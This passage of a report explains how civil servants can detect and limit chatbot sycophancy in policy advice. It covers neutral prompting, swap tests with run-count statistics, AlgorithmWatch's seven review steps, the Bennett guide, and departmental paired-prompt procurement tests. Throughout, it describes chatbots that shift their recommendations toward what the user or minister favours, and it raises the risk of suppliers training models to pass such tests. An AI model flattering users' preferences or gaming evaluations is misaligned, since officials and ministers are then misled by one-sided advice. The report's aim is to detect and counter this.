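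Officials can mostly avoid the conflict by separating facts about the problem from facts about what people want to hear. The prompt needs to include the size of the charge, which patients would pay it, how hospitals would collect it and what the attached documents cover. It can leave out that the minister likes the scheme. A manager who wanted a fresh opinion from LSE's new colleague would likewise explain the scheme without mentioning the minister's hopes.

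Some facts the chatbot needs also reveal what ministers want. For example, "The minister won't spend more than £5 million" reveals a preference but also rules out options. The official can give the same limit by writing "The budget is £5 million". A manifesto promise is harder to disguise, and if the official leaves it out, the chatbot may suggest alternatives that ministers have already rejected. The official could first ask about the effects of the charge without mentioning the promise, and mention it only when asking for ways to carry it out.

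Training Journal's *Generative AI rollout in government* describes trainers who tell officials to draft a ministerial briefing without AI first, so that they understand the argument well enough to defend it. This probably also makes officials less likely to accept a chatbot's framing. But an official who then pastes the draft into a chatbot for comments gives it a strong cue about which view they favour. It would be better to ask the chatbot the neutral question without showing it the draft, then compare its answer with the draft.

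### The swap test

Even a careful official will miss some cues. A swap test checks whether a cue affected the answer by running the prompt again with only that cue changed. AlgorithmWatch's German guide *Chatbots & demokratische Entscheidungsträger\*innen* (Loi, Marsh and Helming, July 2026) recommends it as the check for sycophancy. The user repeats a similar prompt with a different focus or audience and looks for material changes in the recommendation or priorities.

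The official has to be careful about what to swap. In the English version of the guide, Helming and Marsh give an example in which officials ask for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When they ask how to cut congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends public transport. This is a useful way to explore options, but it doesn't test for sycophancy, because the second question has a different goal and the best answer may therefore be different. For the missed-appointments charge, the two versions should differ only in whether the reader favours or opposes it.

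The guide does not tell users to repeat each version, and a single run of each means little. Suppose a chatbot recommends the charge 60 percent of the time, whichever reader the prompt describes. If an official runs each version once, the two recommendations will differ by chance 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In half of those cases, the difference will look like sycophancy.

The next table shows how many runs it takes to tell a cue's effect from chance. The middle column gives the smallest gap between the two counts that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time if the cue made no difference and the chatbot recommended the charge half the time. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the chatbot recommends the charge 70 percent of the time to a supporter and 40 percent of the time to an opponent.

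| Runs of each version | Gap needed | Chance of detecting a real difference of 70 to 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% |
| 20 | 7 | 43% |
| 40 | 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 15 | 99% |

An official who runs each version ten times and gets 7 recommendations from one and 4 from the other hasn't shown that the chatbot is sycophantic, although it may well be. Ten runs of each version will reveal only a very large effect, so finding no clear difference is weak evidence that the chatbot isn't sycophantic.

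As in the test of a critic, each run needs a new conversation, and someone who can't see which version produced an answer should record its recommendation and findings. Comparing more findings makes a false alarm more likely. If the official checks eight findings separately, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸).

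Few officials will have time to read 80 answers. A single swap is nearly worthless as a measurement, but it takes about two minutes and is worth doing because it can turn up missing evidence. Suppose the answer for the charge's opponent mentions the study in which charges deterred poorer patients, and the answer for its supporter doesn't. Whether sycophancy or chance left the study out, the official now knows about it and can check it in the review and put it in the submission.

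### AlgorithmWatch's seven steps and the Bennett guide

The swap test belongs to a longer procedure that gives someone else a chance to catch what the user missed. Loi and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. Decide whether the chatbot's answers could change anyone's view of the goal, the interests at stake, the causes, the options or the reasons for a decision. Extracting figures from a document doesn't count.
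2. Name one person who is responsible for how the chatbot is used and what the team accepts from it, and a second person to review this.
3. Make sure both know the risks, including sycophancy.
4. The responsible person challenges the answers, for instance by varying the prompts, asking colleagues to write some, consulting experts or searching the literature.
5. The same person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other framings they considered.
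6. The reviewer checks the answers and the record, and has the earlier steps repeated if the challenge was inadequate.
7. The team meets periodically to discuss examples and recurring problems.

The record shows the reviewer which ideas came from the chatbot, information that clearance normally lacks. In Helming and Marsh's worked example, the official lists the main interests and trade-offs from the department's own files before opening the chatbot, and marks everything added afterwards. After seeing the record, the manager decides that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist, and plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the department's.

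The official could still put a cue in every prompt and record all the prompts accurately. A reviewer who works for the same minister may see nothing odd in them, so the reviewer should ask whether each prompt revealed a preferred answer. The example is fictional, and Loi and colleagues are still seeking comments from governments to adapt the guide to practice. Nobody has tested whether teams that follow the steps produce less one-sided advice.

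The Bennett Institute for Public Policy published *Using Large Language Models responsibly in the civil service*, a guide for British officials, in March 2025. Its author, Aleksei Turobov, talked to civil servants in several departments about where they needed AI. The guide sets safeguards for four levels of use, from basic tasks to critical decisions. It also sorts uses into prohibited, restricted and controlled, and bars material classified as secret from public models. According to Government Transformation's *New guide published to help Civil Servants use AI responsibly*, the guide is 80 pages long, includes templates for policy analysis and ministerial briefings, and recommends audit trails.

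The Bennett guide is more useful for setting up a service, since it covers security, pilots and a central team to share good practice, but AlgorithmWatch's is better on sycophancy. The difference matters most for summaries. According to Government Transformation, the Bennett guide treats summarising documents as a low-risk task, but a summary of the evidence on charges is where the study on poorer patients is most likely to be left out. Under AlgorithmWatch's first step, the same summary would need a reviewer and a record, because it could change which options the official considers.

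The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Balancing innovation and accountability* (2025), which introduces the guide, says that better prompting will bring "consistent, reliable results". Consistency is a good aim, but it doesn't rule out sycophancy, because a chatbot that supports the minister's plan every time is also consistent.

### What only a department can do

A department that runs its own chatbot can change the system prompt for everyone. It could use the AI Security Institute's instruction to turn statements into questions, or have a separate model remove cues before the main model sees the prompt. The second method did better in the experiment, but the Institute warns that automatic rewriting can subtly change what a user meant. For example, an official who asks for the best case against the charge might get a balanced assessment instead. The tool should show its rewritten question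 and let the official correct it. The experiment also didn't cover instructions, such as "summarise the attached review", which officials write more often than bare opinions.

Before buying a chatbot, a department could test it on pairs of policy prompts that differ only in the reader's preference. Fifty pairs with 40 runs of each version would produce 4,000 answers, which are cheap to generate but expensive to grade. *Pander Score* (2026) describes how to write such prompts. Its prompts balance users who doubt a claim, believe it or are undecided, vary in length and tone, and include formal memos and policy decisions.

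The department would need to measure both how often a model's verdict changes with the wording of a question and how often the model sides with the user when the wording is neutral. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) reported both for nine open models, using the same social situations in eight wordings. If *k* of the eight answers side with the user, the score for changes in verdict is *k*(8 − *k*)/28. It reaches its maximum of 0.57 when four answers side with the user, and is 0 when none or all eight do. The second measure is needed because a model that always sides with the user also scores 0 on the first. The department should add some pairs of prompts in which the evidence changes and the answer ought to change with it. It should also keep its prompts secret, because suppliers may otherwise train their models to pass them, and repeat the test after each update.

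Logs would allow a more realistic test. A department could count how many prompts in a random sample contain a cue, then rerun those without it to see how much difference the cue makes to real work.

A department can also compare answers across teams. If the health, finance and communications teams all report "limited evidence" for reminders, someone should check whether they reached that view independently or got the phrase from the same chatbot. Helming and Marsh advise assuming that such similarity comes from a shared influence until somebody has compared the prompts.

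No government seems to have published a paired test of this kind on policy prompts, or an analysis of its logs for cues. Britain has some of what this would require. The Central Digital and Data Office's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* places drafting assistants in the second of four risk bands, which calls for testing, a bias screen, light red-teaming and alerts when a tool's behaviour drifts. Low-stakes summarising falls in the lowest band, with basic testing and usage logs. *Prompting Guidance*, from the environment department, Defra, suggests generating several versions of a prompt and trying different suppliers' models, though it is mainly for software work. *Prompt Engineering* says that developers can monitor whether a tool gives similar answers to similar questions. Two prompts that differ only in the minister's opinion would be an obvious pair to include. The AI Security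 Institute has already built a test of this kind with prompts about pasta and football, so it could presumably design one for policy.

### Time, confidentiality and disclosure

Researchers have tested rewording and structured reasoning, but only on short prompts outside government. They have used paired prompts to measure sycophancy, but not to find out whether officials who run swap tests write better submissions. The seven steps, purchase tests and log sampling are proposals. It makes sense to start with the measures that take the least effort. Every official can ask neutral questions. A single swap is quick enough to use on any submission where the minister has a known preference, and a department can carry out the 40-run tests centrally a few times a year.

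Records and reviews take longer. Government Communications gives lack of time as one reason that human checks fail, since people who use a tool to save time don't want to spend that time checking. Loi and colleagues insist that the review is not optional, even under time pressure. That rule is hard to enforce when staff are rushed, so the record has to be short. Half a page with the main prompts, the checks and what changed would usually be enough.

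Swap tests also raise a small confidentiality problem. A prompt saying that the health secretary opposes their own policy would look strange if the log leaked. Writing "the reader opposes the charge" avoids this, but won't show how naming the minister affects the chatbot's answer. Trying several suppliers' chatbots, as Defra suggests, sends the same unpublished policy to more companies, so officials should use only tools the department has approved for that material.

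Disclosure is the hardest drawback to judge. A record that shows how an official challenged a chatbot is good evidence of objectivity, but it may also show which objections the department considered and rejected. British law lets departments withhold some material on the formulation of policy, subject to a public interest test, so officials can't assume that their prompts will stay private. Some might write more careful prompts. Others might use a chatbot on a personal phone, as some Australian public servants already did with unauthorised tools, and the official log would then look more neutral than the work they actually did. A department that samples logs should therefore remove names, keep the results out of staff appraisals and tell officials so before it starts.
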